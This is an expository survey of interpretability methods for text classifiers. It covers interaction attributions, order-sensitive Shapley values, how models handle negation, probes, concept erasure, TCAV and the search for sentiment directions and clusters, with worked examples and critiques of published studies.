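$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 st\,F_{ij}\big(x' + st\,(x-x')\big)\,ds\,dt$$

Here $F_{ij}$ is the second derivative of the score with respect to inputs $i$ and $j$, $s$ and $t$ run from 0 to 1, and $st$ is the fraction of the way from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. In the formula used earlier for partly present words, $0.8g - 0.3n - 1.1gn$, the second derivative is −1.1 everywhere. The integral of $st$ is 1/4, so "not" changes the score for "good" by −0.275, and "good" changes the score for "not" by the same amount, giving the pair −0.55. The other half of the −1.1 is included in the words' own terms, which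 are +0.525 for "good" and −0.575 for "not". The four numbers add up to −0.6, as they should. For the same classifier, the subtraction gives an interaction of −1.1, twice the −0.55 from this method.

Many networks use ReLU, a function made of two straight pieces, so their second derivatives are zero wherever they are defined. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth curve when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network.

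The main language example is the sentence "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, called it positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network, which looks at short runs of words, called it negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, including the one between "movie" and "bad".

Two negative words can also interact positively without negation. Janizek and colleagues found this with several negative adjectives describing the same noun, because each additional adjective lowers the score less. Suppose a classifier can't score below −1, and gives "bad" −0.8 and "boring" −0.7. Together they score −1, so the interaction is −1 + 0.8 + 0.7 = +0.5. Since "not" is itself mildly negative, "not bad" could produce a positive interaction in the same way. The stronger evidence that DistilBERT learned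 negation is that it scored the whole sentence as positive, which diminishing effects of negative words can't explain.

These calculations have become more efficient. *SPEX* (2025) reports that earlier general-purpose methods could handle about 20 inputs. Its own method handles about 1,000 by assuming that few interactions matter, but it needs tens of thousands of model runs. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) needs a tenth as many because it uses the fact that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually do too. But a faster calculation still can't distinguish the order-blind classifier from the order-aware one, because both have an interaction of −1.1.

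### Scoring positions as well as words

Order-sensitive Shapley Values, which Lu and Datta introduced in 2022, treat a text of $n$ words as a game with $2n$ players. Each word has one player for its presence and another for its position. The formula is the ordinary Shapley formula with twice as many players:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N' \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(2n-|S|-1)!}{(2n)!}\,\big[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\big]$$

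$N'$ is the set of all $2n$ players. To find $F(S)$, the method replaces every word whose presence player is missing from $S$, for example with a mask token. It also shuffles the words whose position players are missing from $S$, then averages the classifier's scores over the resulting texts.

Shuffling can be absolute or relative. If the position players of *a* and *b* are in $S$, absolute shuffling of the sequence *a b c d* keeps *a* first and *b* second, so it can produce only *a b c d* and *a b d c*. Relative shuffling keeps *b* right after *a* but lets the pair move along the sequence, so it can also produce *c a b d* or *d c a b*. A network depends on relative order if it detects "not good" as a unit wherever it occurs, and on absolute position if it treats the second word of a sentence as the subject.

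For "not good", assume that a single word gets the same score in either position. The results are then:

| Classifier and method | "good" | "not" | Position of "good" | Position of "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either, ordinary Shapley values | +0.25 | −0.85 | – | – |
| Order-blind, either shuffle | +0.25 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 |
| Order-aware, absolute shuffle | +0.30 | −0.80 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Order-aware, relative shuffle | +0.39 | −0.71 | −0.14 | −0.14 |

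Every row adds up to −0.6. The position scores distinguish the two classifiers, but they are small even for the classifier that depends entirely on order to tell "not good" from "good not". With absolute shuffling, fixing the position of one word in a two-word text also fixes the other, so the words can only change places when both position players are missing. Relative shuffling lets them change places more often. It is safer to compare position scores between classifiers, using the same text and the same shuffle, than to draw conclusions from their size.

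Doubling the number of players makes exact calculation much harder. For a 15-word review, the number of combinations rises from 32,768 to about 1.07 billion, so Lu and Datta sample instead. On sequences of eight symbols, they needed roughly 2,300 to 2,500 runs per sequence, compared with about 330 for ordinary Shapley values.

### Testing the method on known rules

Lu and Datta tested their method on the artificial sequences described earlier, where the correct explanation was known. They trained one network on each of three rules: the sequence begins with a repeated symbol, it contains a repeated symbol side by side, or it contains a repeated symbol anywhere. The sequence 1 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 satisfies all three, but for different reasons. Ordinary Shapley values gave the same explanation for all three networks, assigning equal importance to the two 1s and none to anything else. The new method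 also credited the positions of the 1s in the networks trained on the first two rules, and gave positions no credit in the third, where order was irrelevant.

They then calculated how closely each method's scores correlated with the correct ones:

| Method | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Order-sensitive, absolute shuffle | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Order-sensitive, relative shuffle | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Ordinary Shapley values | 0.76 | 0.76 |
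| Gradient | – | 0.40 |
| Integrated gradients, two baselines | – | 0.05 and 0.12 |

The 0.76 is lower largely because ordinary Shapley values have no position scores, so Lu and Datta entered zeros for them. On the word scores alone, ordinary and order-sensitive values both reached 0.99. The comparison is fairer to the gradient methods, because this kind of transformer adds a separate position vector to each word's vector, and a gradient can be computed for both. Even on the word scores, though, their correlations were only 0.35 to 0.55 and varied widely between runs. Lu and Datta's suggested explanation is that the path between a baseline and a real position vector passes through points that don't correspond to any valid sequence.

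### "Good not gonna lie"

Lu and Datta tested four sentiment models trained on film-review sentences: BERT, DistilBERT, RoBERTa (a version of BERT with an improved training procedure) and StructBERT, whose pre-training was meant to make it sensitive to word order. The reviews had too few examples of the construction they wanted, so they generated 3,072 sentences from a template, such as "The movie is not good." and "This film was very boring!" Half contained a negation. Accuracy was almost uninformative, because DistilBERT got 99% of the negated sentences right and every other result was 100%.

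The position scores, which measure the credit given to word order, were substantial for "not bad" in all four models. For "not good" they were smaller in every model and negligible in BERT and DistilBERT. Lu and Datta's explanation is that "not" already counts as negative, so a model can label "not good" correctly by adding up the sentiment of each word, but it can't do that with "not bad". *On Positivity Bias in Negative Reviews* (2021) points to a possible source of this association. It reports that BERT classifiers judged 88.6% of the sentences with a negation in negative reviews to be negative. That figure is weak evidence about "not" itself, though, since most sentences in a negative review are probably negative anyway.

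If BERT and DistilBERT pay little attention to the order of "not" and "good", a "not" *after* "good" should mislead them. Lu and Datta took the sentences without negation and added one of five phrases, such as "not gonna lie" or "never as expected", to make 7,680 sentences like "The movie is good not gonna lie". They also made one version with a comma before the phrase and another with the phrase at the front.

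| Accuracy (%) | DistilBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | StructBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, phrase at the end | 85 | 85 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative, phrase at the end | 96 | 91 | 99 | 100 |
| Positive, comma before phrase | 96 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative, comma before phrase | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Positive, phrase at the front | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Negative, phrase at the front | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

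Adding the comma or moving "not gonna lie" does not change which words the sentence contains. If BERT had been adding up words and the extra "not" had made the total negative, it should also have misclassified "not gonna lie the movie is good". Its correct classification of that sentence also rules out a classifier that reverses every adjective anywhere after a "not". BERT and DistilBERT seem to respond to a "not" close to the adjective, on either side.

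The negative sentences also support this. Adding a merely negative word to "The movie is bad" can't make it positive, yet BERT got 9% of such sentences wrong, probably because it treated the trailing "not" as negating "bad".

The comma's role is less clear. *Sentiment Analysis* (2020), a survey, explains that systems have often assumed a negation's scope runs from the word after the cue to the next punctuation mark. *NegBERT* (2019) discusses the concern that trained systems learn punctuation as a surface signal for where scope ends, and finds that its own BERT model did worse on product and film reviews when punctuation didn't mark the boundary. BERT may therefore be relying on the comma, a signal that works in most edited text.

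Lu and Datta's results support only a weaker version of their conclusion that BERT does not learn negation properly. A model that ignored word order entirely would treat "good not" like "not good" and get nearly all the positive sentences wrong, but BERT got 85% of them right. Each phrase appears in a fifth of the sentences, so one difficult phrase could account for the whole drop in accuracy. "Good not as expected" is also harder to interpret than "good not gonna lie", and some people might read it as expressing disappointment.

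BERT may encode negation scope even when it fails to use it. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) reviews work in which several of BERT's attention heads, the units that control which words exchange information, tracked negation scope before any training on that task. A probe could find scope in such a model even if the model's sentiment predictions depended on how close "not" was.

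### Better accuracy without better use of order

A model can score higher on a test of word order without having learned word order. HANS is a set of sentence pairs for testing models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "The doctors visited the lawyers" doesn't imply "The lawyers visited the doctors", but a BERT model trained on ordinary pairs usually predicts that it does. Its accuracy is below 20% on HANS pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow.

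Lu and Datta compared this model with one whose training data also included reversed sentences. The extra data raised accuracy from 58% to 67% on HANS as a whole, and to 100% on pairs with swapped nouns. On the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, the words' combined push towards "follows" fell from 1.01 to 0.36. The positions' combined push towards the correct answer hardly changed, moving from −0.60 to −0.58. The model had apparently become less likely to predict "follows" whenever the words overlapped.

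Lu and Datta tested this by pairing each sentence with an exact copy of itself. The original model accepted every pair, as it should, but the augmented model accepted only 64%. A third model, retrained on examples that a classifier ignoring word order can't learn, scored 72% on HANS and accepted 94% of the copies. Its positions had a slightly stronger influence, at −0.69. That small difference is weak evidence for a diagnosis, but the test with identical sentences is convincing without it.

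HANS is still hard for models the size of BERT. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT scored 9.5% on sentence pairs that share words but where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Training it to avoid suspected shortcuts raised the average score to 54%, with a spread of 19 points between training runs.

### How far template results carry over

Lu and Datta's basic sentences use 21 different words. Templates like these, which are also the basis of the CheckList test suite, let researchers change one thing at a time, which is necessary to separate the effect of the position of "not" from the effect of its presence. But they can't show how often a real review would mislead the model. Few people write "good not gonna lie" without a comma in a published film review, though many might in a social media post.

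The only negation cues in the template sentences are "not" and "never". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) lists 214 cues, including 167 words with a negative prefix or suffix, such as "uncomfortable" and "careless". It cites estimates that 28% of sentences in books and about 9% in Wikipedia contain a negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that models had very different accuracy on statements with the same content depending on whether the negation was a prefix or the word "not".

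Tan and Blanco also tried to improve models' handling of negation by training them to predict whether the next sentence in an article would contain a negation. RoBERTa's accuracy on questions about negated passages rose from 54.1% to 68.0%, while a Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved by less than one point. In their own comparison, RoBERTa reached 63.9% after further training on a standard task, so learning about negation may account for only about 4 of the 14 points. This suggests that generic further training does help RoBERTa, although Tan and Blanco say it doesn't and attribute such gains to learning about negation.

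### Negation in current language models

Recent large language models still make mistakes with negation that few people would. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and then negated them, as in "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model had answered the original question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated one in 37% to 71% of cases, depending on the model. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. The models repeated an answer more often when they had been more confident in it originally.

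These questions are strange enough that a model might treat the "not" as a typing error. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) used more natural prompts, having six open-weight models complete sentences like "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". The models preferred the right answer in only 45% to 58% of cases with the negation, compared with 92% to 97% without it.

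Yet in 95% to 98% of cases, the negation moved the scores in the right direction. If adding "not" cuts the lead of "frog" over "mammal" from 3 to 1, the model has responded to "not" but still outputs "frog". A heatmap would show a clear contribution from "not" even though the answer is wrong. Zhou and colleagues traced part of the problem to attention in the later layers, which promoted words associated with the negated term. Disabling that attention raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%.

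The two groups disagree about how the models reach a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues found that the models mainly build a representation of the negated phrase, so that "not gas" promotes "solid" and "liquid". Yoon and colleagues found that models suppress the original answer and promote a default alternative of the same type, such as "Paris" when the answer is a city. The tasks differ enough that both findings could be right.

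In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana raised overall accuracy on negation tasks by up to 3.17% with prompts that warned the model about negation or gave it a persona. But the results became unstable when they rearranged the prompts without changing their meaning.

Large models can also tolerate a lot of shuffling. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026), reasoning models given shuffled words from worked solutions to competition mathematics problems still gave the right answer 62% to 90% of the time. When random words replaced the originals, accuracy fell below 3%. Models may need little word order to find an answer in a shuffled solution, so this doesn't show that the same models would confuse "good not" with "not good".

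The evidence is more favourable for sentiment itself. In *Why do Large Language Models Judge Differently than Humans?*, Messerschmidt, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, a model from 2024, label about 150,000 sentences and phrases from film reviews. It gave the opposite label to the human annotators in 2,735 cases, or 1.8%. The researchers examined 457 of these and attributed only 6 to double negation, compared with 72 to contradictory wording and 30 to sarcasm. They had no category for single negations, and GPT-4o may have seen this widely used dataset in training. GPT-4o's label was also sometimes better than the human one. For example, one of the six double negations was "Never seems hopelessly juvenile", which the annotators had rated slightly negative and GPT-4o called positive.

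## Looking for a named concept in a model's internal activations

Word scores can show that "dozed off" lowered a review's score, but not whether the classifier treats both "dozed off" and "checked my watch twice" as signs of boredom. To find out whether a network has learned such a concept, researchers examine its activations. The methods in this section start with a named concept and examples of it.

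### Training a probe

To build a probe for boredom, a researcher collects reviews that people have marked as expressing boredom or not, runs them through the trained network and records the activations at one layer. The network's weights stay fixed. Since each token has its own vector, the researcher averages the vectors or takes the last one. The probe is usually a logistic regression:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

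Here $h$ is the review's vector, $p$ is the estimated probability that the review expresses boredom, and $w$ and $b$ are learned during training. The weights $w$ define a direction, and the further a review's vector lies along it, the higher the probability. The researcher tests the probe on new reviews and repeats the process at other layers.

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) found that probes detected positive or negative sentiment best in the middle layers of LLaMA models. The probes were up to 14% more accurate than prompting the same models. The models may have had information about sentiment that they did not use when prompted, but the difference in accuracy doesn't prove it.

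*Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) suggests that, for at least one model, a probe may outperform the model simply because the model's cut-off between "positive" and "negative" is badly placed. Qwen2.5 3B labelled 81% of a set of film-review sentences correctly, while a probe of its activations reached 91% on another sample. But a simple classifier given only the difference between Qwen's scores for the two labels also reached 91%. Qwen's scores already separated the sentences well, and most of its errors came from the cut-off.

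A probe can also succeed by learning the concept during its own training, rather than by finding it in the network's activations. Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, describe the worry that a probe memorises its task. A probe can identify a word from its token vector, so with enough examples it can learn that "tedious" goes with boredom. Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to measure this. The researcher gives every word a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. If a probe scores 90% on the real concept and 88% on the random labels, the 90% is little evidence that the network encodes the concept.

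A probe that passes this check still shows only that the activations encode the concept. Testing whether the classifier relies on the concept requires changing the activations and measuring the effect on the prediction.

### Erasing what the probe found

If $v$ is a direction of length 1 that represents the concept, the simplest way to erase it is to subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

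$$h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$$

For example, if $h = (2, 1)$ and $v = (0.6, 0.8)$, then $h\cdot v = 2$, and removing the component along $v$ gives $h' = h - 2v = (0.8, -0.6)$. The network then finishes its computation with $h'$ in place of $h$. If the label often changes, the network relied on something along that direction. A second probe can sometimes recover the concept from another direction, so researchers may remove several directions.

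Removing any part of an activation can harm a model's performance, so the effect of removing a concept's direction should be compared with that of removing random directions. Khan and colleagues computed directions for eight emotions, such as joy and disgust, by comparing the average activation for each emotion with the average for the other seven. These directions span seven dimensions. Probes given only a text's position along them labelled 89% of tweets correctly for the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 91% for the 3-billion one. Removing all seven dimensions lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9.3 and 9.7 points, while removing seven random dimensions lowered it by 0.8 and 0.5 points.

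That comparison exaggerates the difference because removing the emotion dimensions changes the activations more. In the larger model, those dimensions contained 8.1% of an activation's squared length, whereas seven random dimensions out of 2,048 contain about 0.35%. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the test, removing only enough of the emotion component to match the size of the random change. This lowered performance by 2.4 points more than random removal did in the smaller model and by 1.1 points more in the larger. On film-review sentences, the differences were 0.7 and 0.6 points, and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

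The matched test probably errs in the other direction, by understating the model's reliance on these dimensions. The change in squared length grows with the square of the fraction removed, so reducing it from 8.1% to 0.35% means removing only about a fifth of the emotion component ($\sqrt{0.35/8.1} \approx 0.21$). The rest stays in the activation, where later layers can still use it. For the larger model on tweets, the true effect therefore probably lies between 1.1 and 9.7 points.

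### Testing with concept activation vectors

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV) estimates how a label's score would change if a text had slightly more of a concept. Kim and colleagues introduced it in 2018 for image classifiers, where one use was to test whether stripes matter for the label "zebra". For text it works as follows:

1. Collect texts that illustrate the concept, and a set of random texts.
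2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets. The vector $v$ perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the concept, is the concept activation vector.
4. For each text $x$ in a test set, calculate the slope of the label's score along $v$:

$$S(x) = \nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

5. Count the fraction of test texts for which $S(x)$ is positive. This is the TCAV score.
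6. Repeat with different random texts, and compare the scores with those of "concepts" made up of random texts.

Here $f(x)$ is the activation at the chosen layer, and $h$ is now the rest of the network, from that layer to the label's logit. If the gradient is $(0.5, -0.2)$ and $v$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$, the slope is 0.30 − 0.16 = +0.14, so moving the activation by 0.1 along $v$ would raise the logit by about 0.014. Fitting $v$ is the same as training a linear probe, and the slope then connects the concept to the classifier's output.

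A tutorial for Captum, a software library of explanation methods, applies TCAV to a small convolutional network trained on IMDb film reviews. The examples of the concept "positive adjectives" are seven tokens long and contain phrases such as "so good" or "even greater", surrounded by full stops and padding. The neutral examples are random fragments of poetry. For three positive sentences, including "It was a fantastic play!", positive adjectives scored consistently high in two layers and against five sets of neutral fragments. For three negative sentences, they scored lower than the neutral fragments.

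The tutorial shows the procedure well but is weak evidence about the network. With three sentences, each TCAV score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The comparison with the neutral concept also adds no information, because a single boundary separates the two sets of examples, and the direction towards the neutral ones is the exact reverse of the direction towards the positive ones. Any sentence with a positive slope along one direction must therefore have a negative slope along the other. Comparing positive adjectives with an unrelated random concept, as in step 6, avoids this problem.

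Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, ran a more thorough test on a RoBERTa classifier of toxic comments. They represented negative sentiment with 100 adjectives in the sentence "They are ___." and measured slopes on 1,000 random tweets. For the label "toxicity", the average TCAV score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for neutral and positive ones. When they added the sentences to the tweets as a check, very negative sentences raised the average probability of "toxicity" by 0.22 and negative ones by 0.12, while neutral and positive ones barely changed it.

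The pattern did not hold when the sentences named a group. With "Black people" or "Muslims" as the subject, even very positive adjectives had high scores for some toxicity labels. With "disabled people", the classifier was no longer sensitive to negative adjectives.

### Necessary and sufficient concepts

A concept is necessary for a label if the classifier never gives the label without it, and sufficient if the classifier gives the label whenever the concept is present. Erasing a concept is closer to testing necessity, because it shows whether the classifier still makes the same predictions without it. TCAV is closer to testing sufficiency, because it estimates how adding some of the concept would affect predictions.

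Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, apply the distinction to abusive language. Negative emotion should be neither necessary nor sufficient for the label "abusive". An offensive joke may contain no negative word, and a sentence saying that a group is oppressed expresses negative emotion but isn't abusive. A classifier that treats negative emotion as sufficient over-relies on it, even though the concept is relevant to the task. This differs from relying on an actor's name, which should have no effect on how a film review is classified.

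They measured sufficiency, but not necessity, in the RoBERTa classifiers Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval, each named after its training data. They used pairs of test sentences such as "[group] are disgusting" and "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". They averaged each classifier's accuracy over every possible cut-off between the labels and subtracted the result from 1. A perfect classifier would score 0, and one that gave abusive and harmless sentences the same range of probabilities would score 0.5, because its accuracy would be 50% at every cut-off. Civil Comments scored 0.41, Jigsaw 0.40 and TweetEval 0.50, so TweetEval could not distinguish abusive sentences from harmless ones.

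Writing such test sentences takes work, and Nejadgholi and colleagues wanted to know whether TCAV could replace them. The usual score only counts how many slopes are positive, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. They added a measure of magnitude, the sum of the positive slopes divided by the number of texts. Some of their results for sentences about unprotected groups, such as teachers, are:

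| Classifier | Disgust: test sentences | Disgust: TCAV magnitude | Anger: test sentences | Anger: TCAV magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Jigsaw | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| TweetEval | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

Both measures rank TweetEval worst of the three but agree on little else, although Nejadgholi and colleagues consider them consistent. For anger, Civil Comments did almost as badly as TweetEval on the test sentences, yet it had the lowest TCAV magnitude. The size of a slope also depends on the scale of a network's activations and logits, which can differ between classifiers for reasons unrelated to the concept. TCAV seems useful here for deciding which classifier to examine first, but it can't replace the test sentences.

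### The sentiment unit

A network can also represent sentiment internally without being trained to classify it. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, solely to predict the next byte of text (roughly the next character). They trained a linear classifier on the network's activations and noticed that a single unit tracked sentiment. A cut-off on that unit's activation labelled 92.30% of IMDb film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units.

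The unit also affected the text the network generated. When Radford and colleagues fixed its value at +1, the reviews were positive ("Best hammock ever!"). At −1 they were mostly negative, though some contained praise, such as "Great little item."

The gap of only 0.58 points shows that the other units add little once this one is available. Radford and colleagues took it as a sign that almost all of the network's information about sentiment was in this unit, but the other units might contain the same information. Training a classifier on the remaining 4,095 units would test this. If that classifier also reached about 92%, the unit would be a convenient place to read sentiment but not the only one.

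Radford and colleagues found the unit using a classifier with an L1 penalty, which pushes most of the classifier's weights to zero. Sajjad and colleagues explain that an L1 penalty picks out a few specialised units, whereas an L2 penalty tends to spread weight over groups of units that work together. An L1 classifier could therefore single out one unit even if many others also tracked sentiment.

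The unit's accuracy on IMDb reviews doesn't show that the network had a general concept of sentiment either. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a classifier using all the units barely improved after about ten labelled examples. With the full training set it reached 95.2%, below the 95.6% of a linear classifier that used common words and short phrases. Radford and colleagues suggest that training on product reviews left the network insensitive to things like hospitality and location. They also suspect it focused on the last few sentences of long reviews.

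### A direction for sentiment

A model may represent a concept as a direction that combines many units, rather than in a single unit. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a direction for sentiment in GPT-2 and in Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They filled a template, "I thought this movie was ___, I ___ it", with positive or negative words and recorded the activations at the adjective. Five methods found similar directions in GPT-2's first layer, with cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.99, where 1 means identical directions. Similarities with a random direction were at most 0.02.

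The direction responded to negation. In "Don't doubt it", the value at "doubt" was negative after GPT-2's first layer and positive by the tenth. The sign flipped in 78% to 100% of 27 such examples, depending on the method used to find the direction. GPT-2 therefore seems to combine at least some negations with the words they apply to before making a prediction.

To test whether the direction affects predictions, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from real film reviews and swapped only the two activations' values along the direction. In a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, swapping along their best direction reversed the answer in 53.5% of cases, compared with 0.6% for a random direction. They found the best direction by searching for the one that changes the output most. Directions found without reference to the output reversed only 12% to 17% of the answers.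 The direction along which sentiment is easiest to read may therefore not be the one the model mainly uses.

Erasing the direction eliminated 76% of the model's above-chance accuracy on film-review sentences, which would take a model from 100% to 62% if chance were 50%. Erasing it only at commas eliminated 36%, equivalent to a fall from 100% to 82%, even though a comma has no sentiment of its own. Tigges and colleagues call this summarisation, meaning that the model gathers sentiment from earlier words and stores it at commas, full stops and nouns such as "movie", where later layers read it.

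Attention rollout heatmaps tend to highlight punctuation. If the model has stored its summary of the sentence there, the heatmap may correctly show where the information was, even though the highlighting looks like a mistake. It would still not show which words the information came from.

### Sentiment in larger models

Later work has found sentiment directions in larger models too, but with very different effects. Radwan (2026), in *Nine Emotion Centroids*, wrote about 50 short passages for each of eight emotions and a neutral category, then averaged a model's activations within each category. The sentiment direction was the one along which the nine averages differed most. Erasing it at every layer and token had these effects on accuracy for film-review sentences:

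| Model | Before | After | Average change with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.0% | 82.5% | −0.15 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.4% | 68.6% | −0.88 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.6% | 50.5% | −0.08 points |

All three models lost more accuracy than removing random directions explains, but this comparison has the weakness that Khan and colleagues corrected for. Removing a direction changes an activation only by the activation's component along that direction. For a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, that component is usually very small, even if the direction has the same length as the sentiment direction, as it did here. The result for Qwen3-8B is especially hard to interpret because its accuracy, 50.5%, is about chance. The model would score this if it could no longer detect sentiment, or if it were too damaged to do the task at all. Testing it on an unrelated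 task would help separate these explanations.

Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, tested whether one direction is enough to represent sentiment. They used GPT-4o to write positive and negative accounts of 221 events in four tones, such as formal and casual, and for four audiences, such as children and specialists. In one event, a restaurant changed a reservation time and told its customers either clearly or badly. In Llama, Mistral and Gemma models, the average difference between activations for positive and negative accounts pointed in nearly the same direction for every tone and audience, with cosine similarities of at least 0.95. But when this shared direction was removed from the difference between an individual pair of texts, 83% to 91% of the difference's length remained.

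The remaining 83% to 91% of the length includes any difference in wording between the two accounts in a pair, so it does not measure how much of the sentiment is somewhere else. Du and colleagues show that part of the remainder reflects tone and audience. When they added its tone components to Llama's activations, blind judges found the output closer to the intended tone in 92.8% of comparisons, while 98.7% of the outputs kept the requested sentiment. The tone components therefore seem to affect how a model expresses sentiment more than whether the sentiment is positive.

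Steering, which adds a direction to the activations, is also weaker evidence of reliance than removing one. It shows that the model can respond to the direction, but not that the model normally depends on it. Steering can also push activations far outside their usual range. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), adding a joy direction produced fluent, cheerful text, while steering the opposite way, towards anger, produced garbled profanity. All three raters agreed that the tone had changed as intended. However, a classifier's answer under such conditions would reveal little about how it labels ordinary reviews.

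### Which concept do the examples pick out?

Every method in this section depends on examples, and a set of examples always has more than one thing in common. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that examples therefore cannot determine the meaning of the concept being tested. For example, an image classifier may have learned to detect a shiny tube with horizontal bars where a person sees an aeroplane.

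The Captum tutorial is a simple example of this problem. Its positive examples consist largely of full stops, and one of the "positive adjectives" is "grotesque". Its neutral examples are lines of poetry. The boundary between the two sets may separate praise from neutral language, but it could just as well separate punctuation from words.

Better examples can rule out some of these alternatives. Nejadgholi and colleagues put all their adjectives into the same short sentence, so the sentence pattern can't explain why negative adjectives scored high and neutral ones scored 0. They also tested an incoherent concept that mixed very negative and very positive adjectives. Adding these sentences to tweets raised the average probability of "toxicity" by 0.11, almost as much as negative adjectives did, but the TCAV score was only 0.01, compared with 0.47 for negative adjectives. TCAV can thus reject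 a set of examples with no common direction, but it can't distinguish between two concepts that the examples share, such as "negative sentiment" and "words that people use as insults".

Räz proposes testing for the same concept with several methods that work in different ways, since they are less likely to make the same mistake. This standard is hard to meet. The five methods that Tigges and colleagues compared agreed closely, but all five were fitted to examples built from the same template and adjectives, so an ambiguity in those examples would affect them all. A check on ordinary web text provides more convincing support. GPT-4 judged the sentiment of the tokens with the most extreme values along each method's direction, and the sign of the value matched its judgment for 78% to 89% of them, depending on the method.

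Räz also suggests building artificial datasets that label the intermediate concepts as well as the final classes, so that researchers know which concepts there are to find. With sparse autoencoders, researchers don't have to choose examples in advance, but someone still has to interpret the resulting features. For reviews, researchers can check an internal method more directly by rewriting the text so that one concept changes, then comparing the effect on the label with what the method predicted. The CEBaB dataset of restaurant reviews makes this possible.

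## Discovering concepts that nobody named in advance

A probe or a concept activation vector can only test for a concept that somebody thought of. A researcher who tests a review classifier for boredom, praise and negation will miss its reliance on Freeman's name. Other methods search the activations for patterns that recur across many texts, and people try to name the patterns afterwards.

### Grouping similar vectors

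Clustering puts vectors that lie close together into the same group. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) applied a clustering method called ConceptX to seven pre-trained language models. They ran news sentences through each model and recorded the vectors for 10 occurrences of each of 25,000 words. A word's vector depends on its sentence, so "fair" in "a fair verdict" and in "the village fair" can end up in different clusters.

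At the start, every vector is a cluster of its own. The algorithm then keeps merging two clusters, always choosing the pair that adds least to the total spread within clusters:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\|\mu_A-\mu_B\|^2$$

Here $|A|$ is the number of vectors in cluster $A$ and $\mu_A$ is their average. The formula gives 2 for merging two single vectors that are 2 apart, and 20 for merging two clusters of 10 vectors each whose averages are 2 apart. Sajjad and colleagues stopped merging when each layer had 1,000 clusters left.

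They then compared the clusters with existing categories, such as parts of speech, suffixes and groups of related words from the WordNet dictionary. A cluster matched a category if at least 90% of its words belonged to it. (The printed formula divides by the size of the category instead, but a single cluster out of 1,000 could hardly contain 90% of all nouns.) In the five models trained on a single language, 44% to 52% of the clusters matched. The two multilingual models reached 66% and 72%, partly because they split words into smaller pieces and many of their clusters contain pieces with the same letters.

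A cluster without a match can still be meaningful. Many unmatched clusters combined several categories, such as place names and the adjectives formed from them.

None of these models had been fine-tuned to classify texts. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Durrani and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of clustering to explain sentiment classifiers. Its method, LACOAT, first sorts the vectors from the training texts into 400 clusters. For a new sentence, it uses integrated gradients to find the most important tokens and looks up the cluster each one belongs to. ChatGPT then describes what the sentence has in common with that cluster.

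Integrated gradients picked out the word "worst" in one negative sentence. At the input of the RoBERTa classifier, the word's cluster contained comparatives and superlatives of both sentiments. Halfway through the network, the word's cluster contained negative adjectives and adverbs. In the last layer, the most important token was the marker at the start of the text. The classifier uses that marker's vector to choose a label, so the clusters in this layer consist of whole sentences.

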